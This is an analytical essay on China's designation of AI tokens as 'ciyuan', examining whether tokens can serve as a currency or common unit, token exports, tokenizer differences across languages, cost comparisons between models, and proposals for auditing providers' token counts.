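The Chinese for "settlement unit" is 结算单位 (*jiesuan danwei*). *Jiesuan* covers everything from transfers between banks to paying at a supermarket till, so it is a more everyday word than "settlement", which in finance usually means the final transfer of money. Liu was talking about billing; in the text on NetEase, he says in the same sentence that the token makes it possible to put numbers on a business model.

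"Value anchor" (价值锚点) is vaguer. In monetary economics, an anchor holds a currency's value steady, as gold or a fixed exchange rate can. The token couldn't do this because its own price moves too much, as DeepSeek's price changes in August and September showed.

Liu's later speeches suggest that he meant a reference point for judging the value of AI services and the data behind them. Xing (2026) reported in *China City News* that Liu, at the August data expo in Guiyang, called the token a basic unit of measurement and a value anchor, and said it connected data, models and computing power. In November he called it the "visible carrier" of data's value, according to Yicai's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景* (2026).

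The token is a poor guide to value even in this looser sense. Li and Wu call it a measuring proxy, not value itself. Their example is CNET, an American technology site that used AI to write finance explainers and then had to review all of them because so many contained errors. Global Times' *Token calls exceed 140 trillion* (2026) reports that Robin Li, the founder of the search company Baidu, wants the industry to count daily active agents instead, meaning agents that complete tasks for people. That number comes closer to measuring results, although an agent can also do its task badly.

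Liu also described tokens as "measurable, priceable and tradable". ChainCatcher's *China's daily Token call volume has increased more than a thousand times* (2026) reports that he linked these properties to a new value system for calling, distributing and settling tokens, and to ways of making money from AI. Providers already measure and price tokens. Tokens are tradable only in the sense that providers sell them, since nobody can resell a used token.

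Xinhua's *“词元”何以成数博会热词* (2026) adds a fourth property, "reusable", and contrasts tokens with bytes, which only record and store information. It is unclear what "reusable" means for a unit of billing, since a customer can reuse the text a model wrote and a provider can reuse cached results, but the customer still pays for each new request. The word describes data, the NDA's real concern, much better.

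### Why a data agency cares about AI bills

Economists call land, labour and capital factors of production, the basic inputs for making other things. The Chinese leadership added data to the list in 2019, and Liu said China was the first country to do so (China Development Research Foundation, 2025). The policy aims to let owners of data register it, sell it, enter it in their accounts and earn an income from it, as landowners can with land.

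Data is hard to price. Land can be measured by area and labour by hours, but a gigabyte of hospital records may be worth a lot to one buyer and nothing to another. Anyone who holds a dataset can copy it at almost no cost. Buyers can't judge a dataset without seeing it, and once they have seen it they may no longer need to pay. China's first data exchange opened in Guiyang in 2015, but trading there stayed far below its founders' hopes. Qiu reported that pricing public data was still among the NDA's tasks for 2026.

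Token billing offers a way around this problem, because the owner can sell answers instead of data. Liu said in his November speech, according to Yicai, that training and inference turn an industry dataset into a service, measured in tokens and priced per call. Tang Hanlin, chairman of the Guizhou data company Shujubao (数据宝), told Xinhua that this replaces one-off data sales with a continuing, metered service. Orders at the company's token subsidiary rose from tens of thousands at the start of the year to several hundred thousand.

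Suppose a general model answers questions about machine faults for 4 yuan per million output tokens. A steelmaker adds its repair records to the model and finds that customers will pay 10 yuan. If they buy 500 million tokens a month, the records appear to bring in an extra 3,000 yuan a month. The steelmaker can now roughly estimate what its data is worth without valuing the records directly.

The estimate could easily be wrong. Some of the extra 6 yuan may reflect better engineering or a trusted brand. Better data may also let the model answer in fewer tokens, so the count could fall as the data becomes more useful.

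Dividing the money is harder still when several companies' data went into one model. If the model looks up documents while answering, the provider can log which ones it used. But training blends millions of documents into the same parameters, and token records can't separate their contributions. Li and Wu are more optimistic about tracing contributions through token records, but they warn that platforms could still set everyone's share as they please.

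So far the NDA has only asked industry to experiment. In its dataset plan of 8 June, it called on companies to "explore" token trading and to build a system for valuing data in tokens. Wang calls this part of the plan speculative in *The PRC's Token Economy Takes Shape*.

Official statistics already treat tokens as part of the data industry. Xinhua reported that Hu Jianbo, head of the National Data Development Research Institute, put that industry at 6.78 trillion yuan in 2025. Data software and "data resource products", a category that includes token services, made up 4.99 trillion yuan of it, with no separate figure for tokens.

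Liu has also cited token use as evidence that the data policy is working. The overseas edition of the People's Daily reported his remark on 24 March that the rise in daily calls showed the value of data being released. The rise does show that people use AI models far more, but token counts don't measure whether the owners of the data earn anything from it.

### Where the currency reading comes from

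Semafor, an American news site, wrote that China had named tokens "after its own currency". It quoted the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, which called the move "widely seen as devising a new form of global currency". Fanatical Futurist (2026), a technology blog, used almost the same words and added that the aim was perhaps to challenge the dollar. The three accounts probably amount to one report, and "widely seen" doesn't identify anyone who holds the view.

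The linguistic argument is that *ciyuan* sounds like the name of a currency. *Yuan* is China's currency unit, and the Chinese names for many foreign currencies also end in it, such as *meiyuan* (美元) for the dollar and *ouyuan* (欧元) for the euro. A Chinese speaker can easily hear the pun.

But Chinese programmers were using 词元 for pieces of text by 2012, years before companies sold access to language models by the token, so they can't have chosen it with AI bills in mind. The terminology committee could still have liked the resemblance to the currency's name in 2026, but that wouldn't explain its choice, because the main rival terms also end in 元. The 元 in the currency's name also has a different history. It is a shorter way of writing 圆 ("round"), which still appears on Chinese banknotes.

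The evidence that people in China connect AI with monetary power is somewhat better. Li and Wu argue that foreign currency systems shouldn't fully anchor the token. They worry that if foreign platforms set the prices, quality standards and payment currency, Chinese buyers will have to accept their terms. Yicai Global's *AI, Tokenization Transform Bretton Woods System's Foundations* (2026) reports that a former vice finance minister told a Shanghai forum in November that AI and tokenization were undermining the logic of the Bretton Woods system, the dollar-centred monetary order that governments agreed in 1944.

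Neither example supports the idea that the token itself is a currency. Li and Wu discuss which currency people use to buy tokens. The former minister was speaking at an asset management forum, where "tokenization" most likely meant recording assets such as bonds on a blockchain, which is unrelated to language models.

### Does the token work as money?

Economists usually define money as something that serves as a unit of account, a medium of exchange and a store of value. The AI token does poorly on all three.

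A unit of account is what people use to state prices and keep their books. When DeepSeek charges 4 yuan per million tokens, the yuan is the unit of account and the token is the thing for sale. For the token to become a unit of account, companies would have to price other things, such as an hour of a lawyer's time, in tokens.

Large companies come closest to doing this internally. Li and Wu describe firms that route all their AI services through a central gateway and charge each department for the tokens it uses. Chang (2026), in *Insert token*, a South China Morning Post article, called tokens a "new corporate currency". But a department's token budget is more like a photocopying allowance, because it limits the use of one kind of service and the company still pays its supplier in ordinary money.

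A medium of exchange has to pass from one person to another. A provider generates tokens for a particular request, and the customer can't use them to pay a landlord or even another AI company. Customers can sometimes sell unused credit or access to an account, and several firms are building platforms to trade tokens, but the buyer is paying money for a claim on future service. Li and Wu, who are generally enthusiastic about the token economy, also conclude that the token isn't yet a stable medium of exchange, because tokens from different models differ too much in quality and usefulness.

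The token is weakest as a store of value. Customers can save only prepaid credit, and its value depends on what the provider later charges and offers. When DeepSeek retired its V4 Pro model in September, it sent requests for that model to V4.1 Flash, so a customer who had been able to save V4 Pro tokens would have received a different product.

Jensen Huang, the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia, has compared tokens to a new commodity, which is closer to the truth. Huanqiu's *“词元”引爆资本热潮* (2026) reports that he expects prices to range from zero to about $150 per million tokens, depending on speed and intelligence. Commodities have sometimes become money, but tokens have none of the properties that let prisoners use cigarettes this way. A cigarette keeps for months, is much like any other and can pass through many hands before someone smokes it.

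### What Chinese law allows

The law on China's central bank, the People's Bank of China, makes the renminbi legal tender and prohibits anyone from issuing coupons to circulate in its place. In 2021, ten government agencies issued a joint notice on virtual currencies such as Bitcoin. It covered currencies that exist in digital form, rely on cryptography and a shared ledger or similar technology, and aren't issued by a monetary authority. Under the notice, running an exchange for them was an illegal financial activity.

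The central bank discussed the subject again at a meeting on 28 November 2025, which the lawyer Helena He Xiao describes in *The Paradox of China's Crypto Regulation and Capital Going Global (Part 1)*, a post on the Blog of the APA. The participants classed stablecoins, whose issuers promise to keep them at a fixed value such as one dollar, as virtual currencies. They confirmed that stablecoins aren't legal tender and must not circulate as money. The National Development and Reform Commission, the NDA's parent ministry, took part, so it is very unlikely that the NDA set out to create a new currency less than four months later.

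Ordinary token billing falls outside these rules because a provider that charges for processing text hasn't issued anything that circulates. A company could change that by letting customers transfer token balances to each other and spend them in shops. The balances would then look much like the coupons that the central bank law prohibits. Putting them on a blockchain could add to the issuer's legal trouble, because they would also look like a virtual currency.

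China already has a state digital currency, the digital yuan, issued by its central bank. Yicai Global's *China Opens Digital Yuan Cross-Border Trade Service Platform* (2026) reports that a new platform began connecting companies in Shanghai, Guangxi and Fujian with trading partners in Southeast Asia in September 2026. The digital yuan is a much more direct way to reduce the dollar's role in trade than ciyuan. Its main handicap is that people can't freely exchange the yuan for other currencies, and renaming the token doesn't change that. Fortune (2025) raised the same limit in discussing proposals for a yuan stablecoin.

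### Token exports and the price of electricity

The better argument for a link with the dollar is based on trade. Oil exporters have long priced most of their oil in dollars, so importing countries need dollars to buy it. If AI became as necessary as oil, and China supplied much of it and charged for it in yuan, foreign companies would need yuan. In that case the token would be the commodity, like oil, and the yuan would still be the currency.

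"Token exports" is the Chinese industry's term for selling AI services to customers abroad. China Daily's *Tokens are China's next goldmine* (2026) gives the example of a designer in Southeast Asia who uses an AI tool running on servers in China to clean up a product photo. Liu Xiaoge, a researcher at a State Council think tank, says in the same feature that such exports need no shipping and can offset some of the risk from tariffs. By September, token exports had become an attraction at China's annual services trade fair, according to Alwihda Info's *How Chinese AI Token Exports Are Reshaping Global Digital Trade* (2026).

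The usual explanation for China's advantage is cheap electricity. Cheng reports that China earns about 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour of exported electricity, and cites industry estimates that using the same energy for AI services can raise its value up to 22 times. At that upper estimate, a kilowatt-hour would be worth 11 yuan, enough to buy 2.75 million output tokens at DeepSeek's off-peak price or about 110,000 at Kimi's price for K3 ($15 per million, or roughly 100 yuan). The value of a kilowatt-hour therefore depends heavily on which model it runs.

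The 22-fold increase isn't profit either, because the seller also has to pay for chips, buildings and staff. DeepSeek reported that on one day in early 2025 its own service used an average of about 227 servers with eight Nvidia chips each, and put the cost of renting them at $87,072. If each server drew 10 kilowatts, they used about 54,000 kilowatt-hours that day. At 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would have cost 27,000 yuan, or about $3,800, which is less than 5 per cent of the rental cost.

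At that ratio, a competitor that paid twice as much for electricity would have total costs only about 4 per cent higher. Cheap power helps, especially for a company running thousands of servers, but it can't explain why some models cost many times more than others. Shi Yuxia, an engineer at a government research institute, made a point similar to Cheng's, attributing the low price of Chinese tokens to better models and China's supply chains as well as energy.

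Chips are a more serious constraint. Zheng Weimin, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told Global Times that Chinese chips process input well but have slower memory, which matters most when a model generates output. His team therefore proposes combining 9,000 Chinese chips for input with 1,000 foreign ones for output. Zheng expects Chinese memory to catch up within one or two years. Until then, China's token exports will depend partly on foreign hardware.

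### How much do foreigners buy?

The most widely cited evidence comes from OpenRouter, an American marketplace that passes developers' requests on to models from many companies. February 2026 was the first month in which Chinese models processed more tokens there than American ones, according to Global Times. Zheng attributes the Chinese models' success abroad largely to better programming ability, and says some are now roughly level with mainstream American models.

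This is good evidence that developers outside China want Chinese models, but it doesn't measure exports. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare models and prices, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and don't appear in its figures. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters. If an American company runs such a model in Texas, OpenRouter counts the tokens as Chinese, although the electricity, the servers and most of the revenue are American.

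Contracts are more direct evidence. In November, Xingyun Technology of Changsha agreed to supply a Hong Kong property manager, New Silkroad Holding Group, with tokens worth up to 2 billion yuan ($300 million) over five years. Yicai Global's *China's Xingyun Technology to Provide Client With Up to USD300 Million of AI Tokens* (2026) reports that the tokens are mainly for the client's business in South Korea. But the first order is for only 200 million yuan, and Xingyun will bill for actual use.

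Such sales do take place, but their size is largely guesswork, and there was no official total as of June. That month, *Token出口与央行数字货币* (Wang Yaqiang, Zheng Huanhuan and Zou Chuanwei, 2026) pointed out that "token exports" wasn't yet a standard concept in regulation or company reports.

### The October export-control draft

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. A Chinese provider could therefore keep selling tokens from servers in China to customers anywhere, even if the model were on the control list.

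| How a foreign customer gets the tokens | Where the model runs | Who sells them | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese provider's API, website or app | China | Chinese provider | Not covered |
| Restricted model that a Chinese provider deploys overseas | Abroad | Chinese provider | Covered |
| Open-weight model that a foreign company downloads | Abroad | Foreign company | Exempt if already public, with simpler licensing for other open-source exports |

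The distinction matters because some customers can't use an API in China. A foreign bank or government agency, for example, may have to keep its data in its own country. Wang, Zheng and Zou list local cloud sites among the ways to sell tokens abroad. If the model were on the control list, the provider would need a licence to serve those customers locally. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

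The draft fits the policy of encouraging token exports. China would keep control of its most sensitive models while selling their output, and the data centres and electricity use would stay in China.

### Which currency do foreign customers pay in?

The comparison with oil fails here, at least for now, because Chinese providers readily charge foreigners in dollars. Kimi prices K3 in dollars on its English-language site. DeepSeek's Chinese price list is in yuan, as Li and Wu note, but its English one is in dollars. OpenRouter, the source of the best-known figures on foreign demand, also sells its credits in dollars.

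Xingyun's contract may be an exception, since its reported value is in yuan. But Chinese companies normally report in yuan whatever currency their customers use, so the figure isn't conclusive.

Wang, Zheng and Zou would like this to change. They argue that AI services are a promising use for central bank digital currencies such as the digital yuan, because the sales are frequent, measurable and easy to supervise. In June, however, they knew of no fully disclosed case of a foreign customer using such a currency to pay for tokens used from a Chinese data centre.

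Providers could encourage customers to pay in yuan by offering a discount, or the government could require it. Either would have a downside, because a developer in Jakarta or São Paulo can already pay in dollars by card and could switch to another company's model by changing a few lines of code. As long as Chinese providers keep billing in dollars, growth in token exports adds to the world's dollar trade.

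## Can tokens from different models be counted in one unit?

Tokens from different models can be added up, but the total doesn't represent a fixed amount of text or work. The token is a good enough unit within one model. However, the same Chinese document can come to nearly twice as many tokens in one model as in another, and the provider with the lower price per token can send the higher bill.

### The comparison with electricity

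Xinhua's *China rolls out "token factories" to drive AI economy* (2026) describes *ciyuan* as a standard unit for measuring, settling and tracking AI use, similar to the kilowatt-hour for electricity. *词元(Token)经济的内涵特征、基本规律与发展策略* (Ouyang Rihui and Huang Zhixuan, 2026), a journal article on the token economy, adds a comparison to the barrel of oil.

The comparison with electricity is partly right. Tokens and kilowatt-hours both let a supplier charge for use instead of a flat fee, and neither measures how much the customer benefits. A kilowatt-hour can cost the same whether it powers an operating theatre or lights an empty office, so wasted tokens are not a reason to reject the token as a unit.

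The kilowatt-hour is useful mainly because one supplier's electricity is as good as another's. Boiling a litre of water takes about a tenth of a kilowatt-hour whoever generated the power, so a household with two offers can pick the lower price. A buyer of AI can't compare token prices this way, because the same text can come to different numbers of tokens in different models, and models differ in how many tokens they need for a task and how well they do it.

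### One text, seven counts

*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) provides the best recent measurements. It counted the tokens in 1,997 English news sentences and their professional translations, using seven current tokenizers. The English text came to between 52,000 and 54,000 tokens on six of them and about 84,000 on the seventh, which is used by Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models.

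The Chinese translation produced a wider spread of token counts. In the table below, the middle column gives Serval's ratio of Chinese to English tokens for the same content. The last column is that ratio multiplied by the English count, so most of its figures are approximate.

| Tokenizer | Chinese tokens per 100 English tokens | Chinese tokens for the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and V4 | 95 | 50,000 |
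| Alibaba Qwen3 | 103 | 55,000 |
| Google Gemma 3 | 109 | 58,000 |
| OpenAI o200k | 126 | 65,000 |
| Meta Llama 3 | 131 | 69,000 |
| Mistral Tekken | 140 | 75,000 |
| Claude, fifth generation | 115 | 97,000 |

Most of the difference comes from what each developer put in its tokenizer's vocabulary. *Tokka-Bench* (2026), a comparison of tokenizers, ran two megabytes of Chinese text through several of them. Kimi K2 used about 42,000 different vocabulary entries, compared with 6,500 for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A tokenizer with more Chinese entries can cover a common word or phrase with one token where another needs several.

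Serval tested this cause by building tokenizers that differed only in how much French their sample text contained. With no French in the sample, a French text took about 1.8 times as many tokens as the English version. When French made up a quarter of the sample, the ratio fell to 1.17. Adding more French helped little and made the tokenizer less efficient on English, so a developer working with a limited tokenizer vocabulary has to choose which languages to favour.

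A model that splits text into more tokens can still be a good deal if its provider charges less for each token. But a buyer can't tell which model is cheaper from the price per token alone.

### Some languages need many more tokens

Comparing tokens per character makes Chinese users seem worse off than they are. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, Chinese, Japanese and Korean take roughly 2.5 to 4.7 times as many tokens per character as English. But a Chinese character carries more meaning than a Latin letter, so a Chinese text needs fewer characters. Serval's comparison is fairer because it uses texts with equal content. There, Chinese took between 5 per cent fewer and 40 per cent more tokens than English, and French took more than Chinese on six of the seven tokenizers.

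Other languages can need far more tokens than English for the same text. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Bengali takes 1.56 times as many tokens as English on the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but about 4.5 times as many on those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral. *The African Language Tax* (2026) covered 20 African languages and 11 tokenizers, and every language needed more tokens than English on every tokenizer. This also matters for China's token exports, since Serval's figures show that a text in Khmer, the language of Cambodia, takes about 6.5 times as many tokens as the English version on DeepSeek's tokenizer.

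It also means that no single ratio converts one model's tokens into another's. By Serval's counts, one DeepSeek token corresponds to about 1.6 Claude tokens in English, 1.5 in French and 1.9 in Chinese. The ratio also varies with the kind of text, though less. Claude used 56 per cent more tokens than Mistral on the English news sentences, and 50 per cent more on a separate set of English texts.

Price bands can magnify such differences. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro in requests of up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 in longer ones. Serval simulated an agent that resends its whole history at every step. The French version passed 200,000 tokens at step 29 and the English one at step 41. Between those steps, each French request used 1.41 times as many tokens as the English one, at twice the price per token, so it cost 2.8 times as much.

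### How the lower price can give the higher bill

The number of tokens in a document is its number of characters multiplied by the average number of tokens per character. The cost of sending it to a model is therefore:

cost = characters × tokens per character × price per token

A document has the same number of characters whichever model processes it, so a buyer can compare models by price per character. This is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens per character. Providers publish the price per token, but the number of tokens per character depends on the tokenizer and the language.

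Suppose a company wants a summary of a Chinese contract file of 100,000 characters. Provider A's tokenizer produces 0.6 tokens per character, the average that DeepSeek gives for its own. Provider B's tokenizer produces 1.93 times as many, or 1.16 tokens per character, using the ratio between Claude and DeepSeek in Serval's data. For illustration, suppose also that A charges 4 yuan per million input tokens and B charges 3 yuan.

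- Provider A: 100,000 × 0.6 = 60,000 tokens, which cost 0.24 yuan.
- Provider B: 100,000 × 1.16 = 116,000 tokens, which cost 0.348 yuan.

B's bill is 45 per cent higher than A's even though its listed price is 25 per cent lower. To match A's bill for this document, B would have to charge about 2.07 yuan per million tokens. For an English document, it could charge about 2.50 yuan, because the two tokenizers differ less in English. At 2.30 yuan, B would be cheaper than A for the company's English contracts but more expensive for its Chinese ones.

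### The same task can take far more work

Tokenizers can explain a factor of about two between current models on Chinese text. Differences in how the models work can be much larger.

In *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a claim from social media that writing prompts in Chinese cuts the cost of AI programming by up to 40 per cent, and they did not find that saving. They gave three models 50 real software bugs to fix, with the descriptions in English and in a professional Chinese translation. Using Chinese raised the number of input tokens by 28 per cent for MiniMax-2.7 and 9 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini, and lowered it by 2 per cent for GLM-5.

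Token use varied far more between models than between languages. With English descriptions, GPT-5.4-mini used about 84,000 input tokens per bug, MiniMax-2.7 about 299,000 and GLM-5 about 1.4 million. Each model ran as an agent that controlled how many files it read and how often it tried again. Reasoning tokens ranged from none for GPT-5.4-mini to about 87,000 per bug for GLM-5. GLM-5 used nearly five times as many input tokens as MiniMax-2.7 but fixed 65 per cent of the bugs, compared with 66 per cent for MiniMax-2.7.

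A buyer can't reliably tell from listed prices which model will cost less. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues that compared listed prices with actual costs in 336 pairings of models and tasks. In about a third of them, the model with the lower listed price actually cost more. Costs also varied substantially when the researchers repeated the same request to the same model.

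Among the strongest current models, one that uses more tokens can cost less. On *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering projects, Claude Fable 5.2 used 210.7 million tokens per attempt and cost $105.08, while GPT-6 Astra used 88.8 million and cost $234.63. Averaged over all kinds of input and output, Fable cost about $0.50 per million tokens and Astra about $2.64. A company that judged efficiency by token counts would pick Astra, even though it cost more and had a lower average score.

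### A token from a better model is worth more

Cost per attempt still doesn't account for whether the attempt succeeded, so Ren and colleagues divide the average cost of an attempt by the success rate. If a model succeeds half the time, a customer needs two attempts on average for each success, so a success costs twice as much as an attempt.

Adjusting token counts for success rate can make a large difference. When GPT-5.4-mini received the bug descriptions in Chinese, it used 9 per cent more input tokens per attempt, but its success rate fell from 36 to 26 per cent. It therefore used about 50 per cent more input tokens for each bug it fixed. The test included no more than 50 bugs per language, so part of the fall in success rate may be due to chance.

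The contract example can include both effects. Suppose output costs four times as much as input at both providers and the visible summary has 1,000 characters. A's model uses 5,000 reasoning tokens and produces a usable summary half the time, while B's uses 20,000 and succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Input price (yuan per million tokens) | 4 | 3 |
| Output price (yuan per million tokens) | 16 | 12 |
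| Document (tokens) | 60,000 | 116,000 |
| Reasoning and summary (tokens) | 5,600 | 21,160 |
| Cost of one attempt (yuan) | 0.330 | 0.602 |
| Share of usable summaries | 50% | 95% |
| Cost per usable summary (yuan) | 0.659 | 0.634 |

B has the lower list price but costs almost twice as much per attempt. It still ends up slightly cheaper per usable summary. The calculation assumes that someone notices a bad summary and that checking is free. In practice, a lawyer's time would cost far more than either model, which strengthens the case for B.

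*OWE-Bench* shows the same effect with real models. At about $1.40 per attempt, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran to the test's full limit and scored 12.4, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol reached only a thirty-second of the limit but scored 14.7. DeepSeek was the better buy only for attempts costing less than about $0.33.

A token's value also depends on what the customer uses it for. Ouyang and Huang estimate that a million tokens create hundreds to thousands of dollars of value in medical diagnosis or contract analysis, a few dollars to tens of dollars in customer service, and less than a dollar in small talk with a video game character. These figures are rough and not based on measurements. The value of electricity also varies with its use, so the range is a weak argument against billing by the token.

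### The seller counts the tokens

The provider counts its own tokens, and there is no independently tested meter like the ones used for electricity, but customers can check part of the count. If the tokenizer is public, they can run it on their own input, as Serval did for six of the seven. Claude's tokenizer isn't public, so Serval had to send 7,991 requests to Anthropic's free counting service and subtract the seven tokens that the service adds to each message. An earlier draft subtracted eight, which undercounted every sentence by one. Anthropic describes the service's results as estimates.

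Output is harder to check because the same text can correspond to several lists of tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four. The customer gets the same word either way and can't prove which tokens the model generated, even if the tokenizer is public.

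One possible safeguard is to make providers disclose how likely the model was to choose each token, since an odd split such as "Da-ma-s-cus" would then look suspicious. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest split. The researchers wrote a simple program that splits a few tokens and reports the higher count if the result is plausible, or the true count if it isn't. They tested it on answers to 600 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. With a small Llama model, the program overcharged by up to 11.2 per cent under the loosest test of plausibility, but by only 0.28 per cent under the strictest. It worked only at settings that make a model's output more varied, such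 as those used for creative writing.

These experiments show that providers could overreport tokens, but not that any company has done so. Providers do have an incentive to overreport, and competition can strengthen it. A provider that advertises a price 20 per cent below its rival's and reports 25 per cent more tokens earns the same for each answer while looking cheaper.

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character instead. If a provider must never gain by reporting a different split of a text into tokens, every split has to cost the same. That includes the split into single characters, so the price of a text has to be the sum of the prices of its characters. A provider can keep its average profit margin by multiplying its old price per token by its average number of tokens per character. At DeepSeek's rate of 0.6 tokens per Chinese character, 4 yuan per million tokens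 would become 2.40 yuan per million characters.

Customers could then check the charge for a visible answer by counting its characters in any word processor. The provider would earn less on texts that its tokenizer splits into more tokens per character, and would probably set different prices for Chinese characters and Latin letters. The larger problem is that customers couldn't check the charge for hidden reasoning, because they don't see that text.

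### Auditing what the customer can't see

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes two ways a provider can inflate the count of hidden reasoning tokens. The provider can report more tokens than the model generated, or it can keep the count accurate but pad the reasoning with useless, irrelevant text that costs little to generate.

Researchers have proposed audits for both. In *CoIn* (2025), the provider computes a digital fingerprint of each hidden token and combines the fingerprints in a structure that fixes the total. An outside auditor uses this structure to verify the count, then checks whether the hidden text is relevant to the answer. In the developers' tests, CoIn detected inflated counts up to 94.7 per cent of the time. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) proposes a check from the customer's side, which uses the question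 and the answer to estimate how much reasoning the model probably needed. That could expose a bill ten times too high, but probably not one that is 10 per cent too high, because the length of genuine reasoning varies so much.

In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded that an audit can't certify a token count if the seller supplies the evidence. They called for evidence outside the seller's control, such as attestation by secure hardware, cryptographic proofs or a rerun of the request by a third party.

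Even a certified count wouldn't show whether the tokens were necessary. Some services have a model work through a question several times and return the most common answer. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) examines a provider that keeps generating attempts after an honest provider would have stopped. The extra tokens are real, and the customer pays for them. An electricity supplier can't add to a customer's usage this way, because the customer decides when to turn an appliance off.

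### Li and Wu's remedies

Li and Wu propose quality grades for tokens alongside their conversion rules, tokenizer register and audits. They are inconsistent about how much work it takes to make tokens comparable. In their theoretical part, they argue that tokens are comparable by nature, without an outside standard, because a model turns text, images and speech into units of the same form. Later they write that comparability doesn't arise automatically, because models differ in their tokenizers, reasoning, caching and quality. The later passage is right, because a common form lets one model process a picture and a sentence together but doesn't make one company's token equal to another's.

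Conversion rules would work reasonably well for visible text, but they would need a separate rate for each pair of tokenizers and each language, and someone would have to update them whenever a developer changed its tokenizer. It would be simpler to require every provider to state what it charges to process the same public sample of Chinese text, much as supermarkets show the price per kilogram beside the price per packet. Li and Wu also want rates that cover images, audio, video and code. These would be more arbitrary, since providers partly choose how many tokens an image counts as.

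The tokenizer register is probably the easiest proposal to carry out. Many developers already publish their tokenizers, and a register would mainly affect those that don't. It would let customers count the tokens in their input and estimate a bill before they commit to a provider, but it wouldn't reveal how long a model will reason.

To address the difference in value, Li and Wu propose quality grades that reflect how well a model completes tasks, how stable its responses are and how much useful output it produces per token. They also suggest industry benchmarks giving the normal range of token use for common tasks, so that a hospital, for example, could spot an unusual bill. But Ren and colleagues found a 17-fold range in token use among three models on the same bugs, so a benchmark wide enough for every honest provider would also let a good deal of padding go unnoticed. Separate ranges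 for each model would be more useful, but they would go out of date with each new version.

Beijing's September action plan proposes tiers based on throughput, response time, energy efficiency and cache use, according to Xinhua. These measure how well a data centre runs but not how good its answers are. *Token驱动智能经济研究报告*, a report the China Academy of Industrial Internet (2026) wrote with dozens of companies, includes accuracy among its proposed measures and suggests separate national indices for the price and quality of tokens. Separate indices seem sensible because they would let buyers decide how much accuracy is worth paying for.

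Li and Wu want audit rules that outsiders can verify and review. Given Hoque and colleagues' findings, outsiders must do more than inspect records the provider supplies.

### Paying for the result

Buyers could avoid most of these problems by paying per finished task. The academy expects pricing to move this way as agents take over whole workflows, with results-based charges alongside subscriptions and pay-per-use.

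A fixed price per result shifts risk to the provider. If provider A from the example charged 0.70 yuan for each usable summary, it would have to cover the cost of failed attempts and reasoning out of that price. It would gain nothing by reporting extra tokens and would have a reason to make its model use fewer. The company could compare A's price directly with B's, regardless of how their tokenizers split the text.

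This works best where both sides can agree on what counts as success. The bugs in Ren and colleagues' paper are a good example, because a repair either passes the software's tests or fails them. A contract summary has no such test. The customer might reject good work to avoid paying, and the provider might do the minimum the customer will accept. Providers would also charge more for unpredictable tasks or refuse them.

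Token billing works better for open-ended tasks because customers can ask for anything and the provider knows it will cover its costs. Many customers could therefore keep paying by the token but choose their provider based on results. They would run a sample of their own tasks through several models, divide each model's total bill by the number of usable answers, and repeat the test when a model or price changed. This would cost little for a large company, but a small one would find a published index more useful.

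### Oil isn't uniform either

Defenders of the token as a common unit can point out that other goods trade in standard units without being uniform. Crude oil varies in density and sulphur content, and refineries pay more for some grades than others. Traders therefore quote a benchmark, such as Brent from the North Sea, and add a premium or discount for the grade. The academy imagines a similar system for AI, with a base price tied to a standard unit of computing power and an "intelligence premium" for the model's ability. It also foresees forward contracts, in which a buyer agrees today on the price of tokens for later delivery.

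This is a good reply to the claim that differences in quality alone rule out a market, but it is less convincing about the unit itself. A barrel is 42 US gallons whatever the grade, so a premium per barrel always applies to the same volume, while the amount of text in a token changes with the tokenizer and the language. That is probably why the academy ties its base price to computing power and not to the token.

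Models are also harder to grade than crude oil. A laboratory can measure the sulphur in a sample of crude, and the result holds for every refinery, but a model's quality depends on the task. One that writes excellent code may be mediocre at Chinese contract law. Models also don't last as long as oilfields, which would have been a problem in September for a buyer with a one-year forward contract for DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

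The comparison works best for open-weight models, which many companies can run. A million output tokens from one version of such a model come from the same tokenizer and the same parameters whoever owns the servers, so buyers can compare sellers by price, as they would with a named grade of crude oil. Buyers would still need to check that they are getting the model they paid for, because Artola Velasco and colleagues cite research on providers that charge for one model and run a cheaper one.

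## What do China's official token figures measure?

The NDA's "daily token calls" are the number of tokens, not requests, that AI models in China process on an average day. The figures are good evidence that AI use in China has grown very fast, but a much less reliable measure of how much AI the country uses at any given time. The NDA doesn't appear to have published a method, and several official figures contradict each other.

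### The official series

The growth columns below treat each figure as exact and assume steady growth between dates.

| Date | Tokens per day | Growth since previous figure | Growth per month | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion | | | |
| Start of 2025 | over 1 trillion | 10-fold | 21% | 3.6 months |
| End of June 2025 | over 30 trillion | 30-fold | 76% | 1.2 months |
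| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | 3.3-fold | 22% | 3.5 months |
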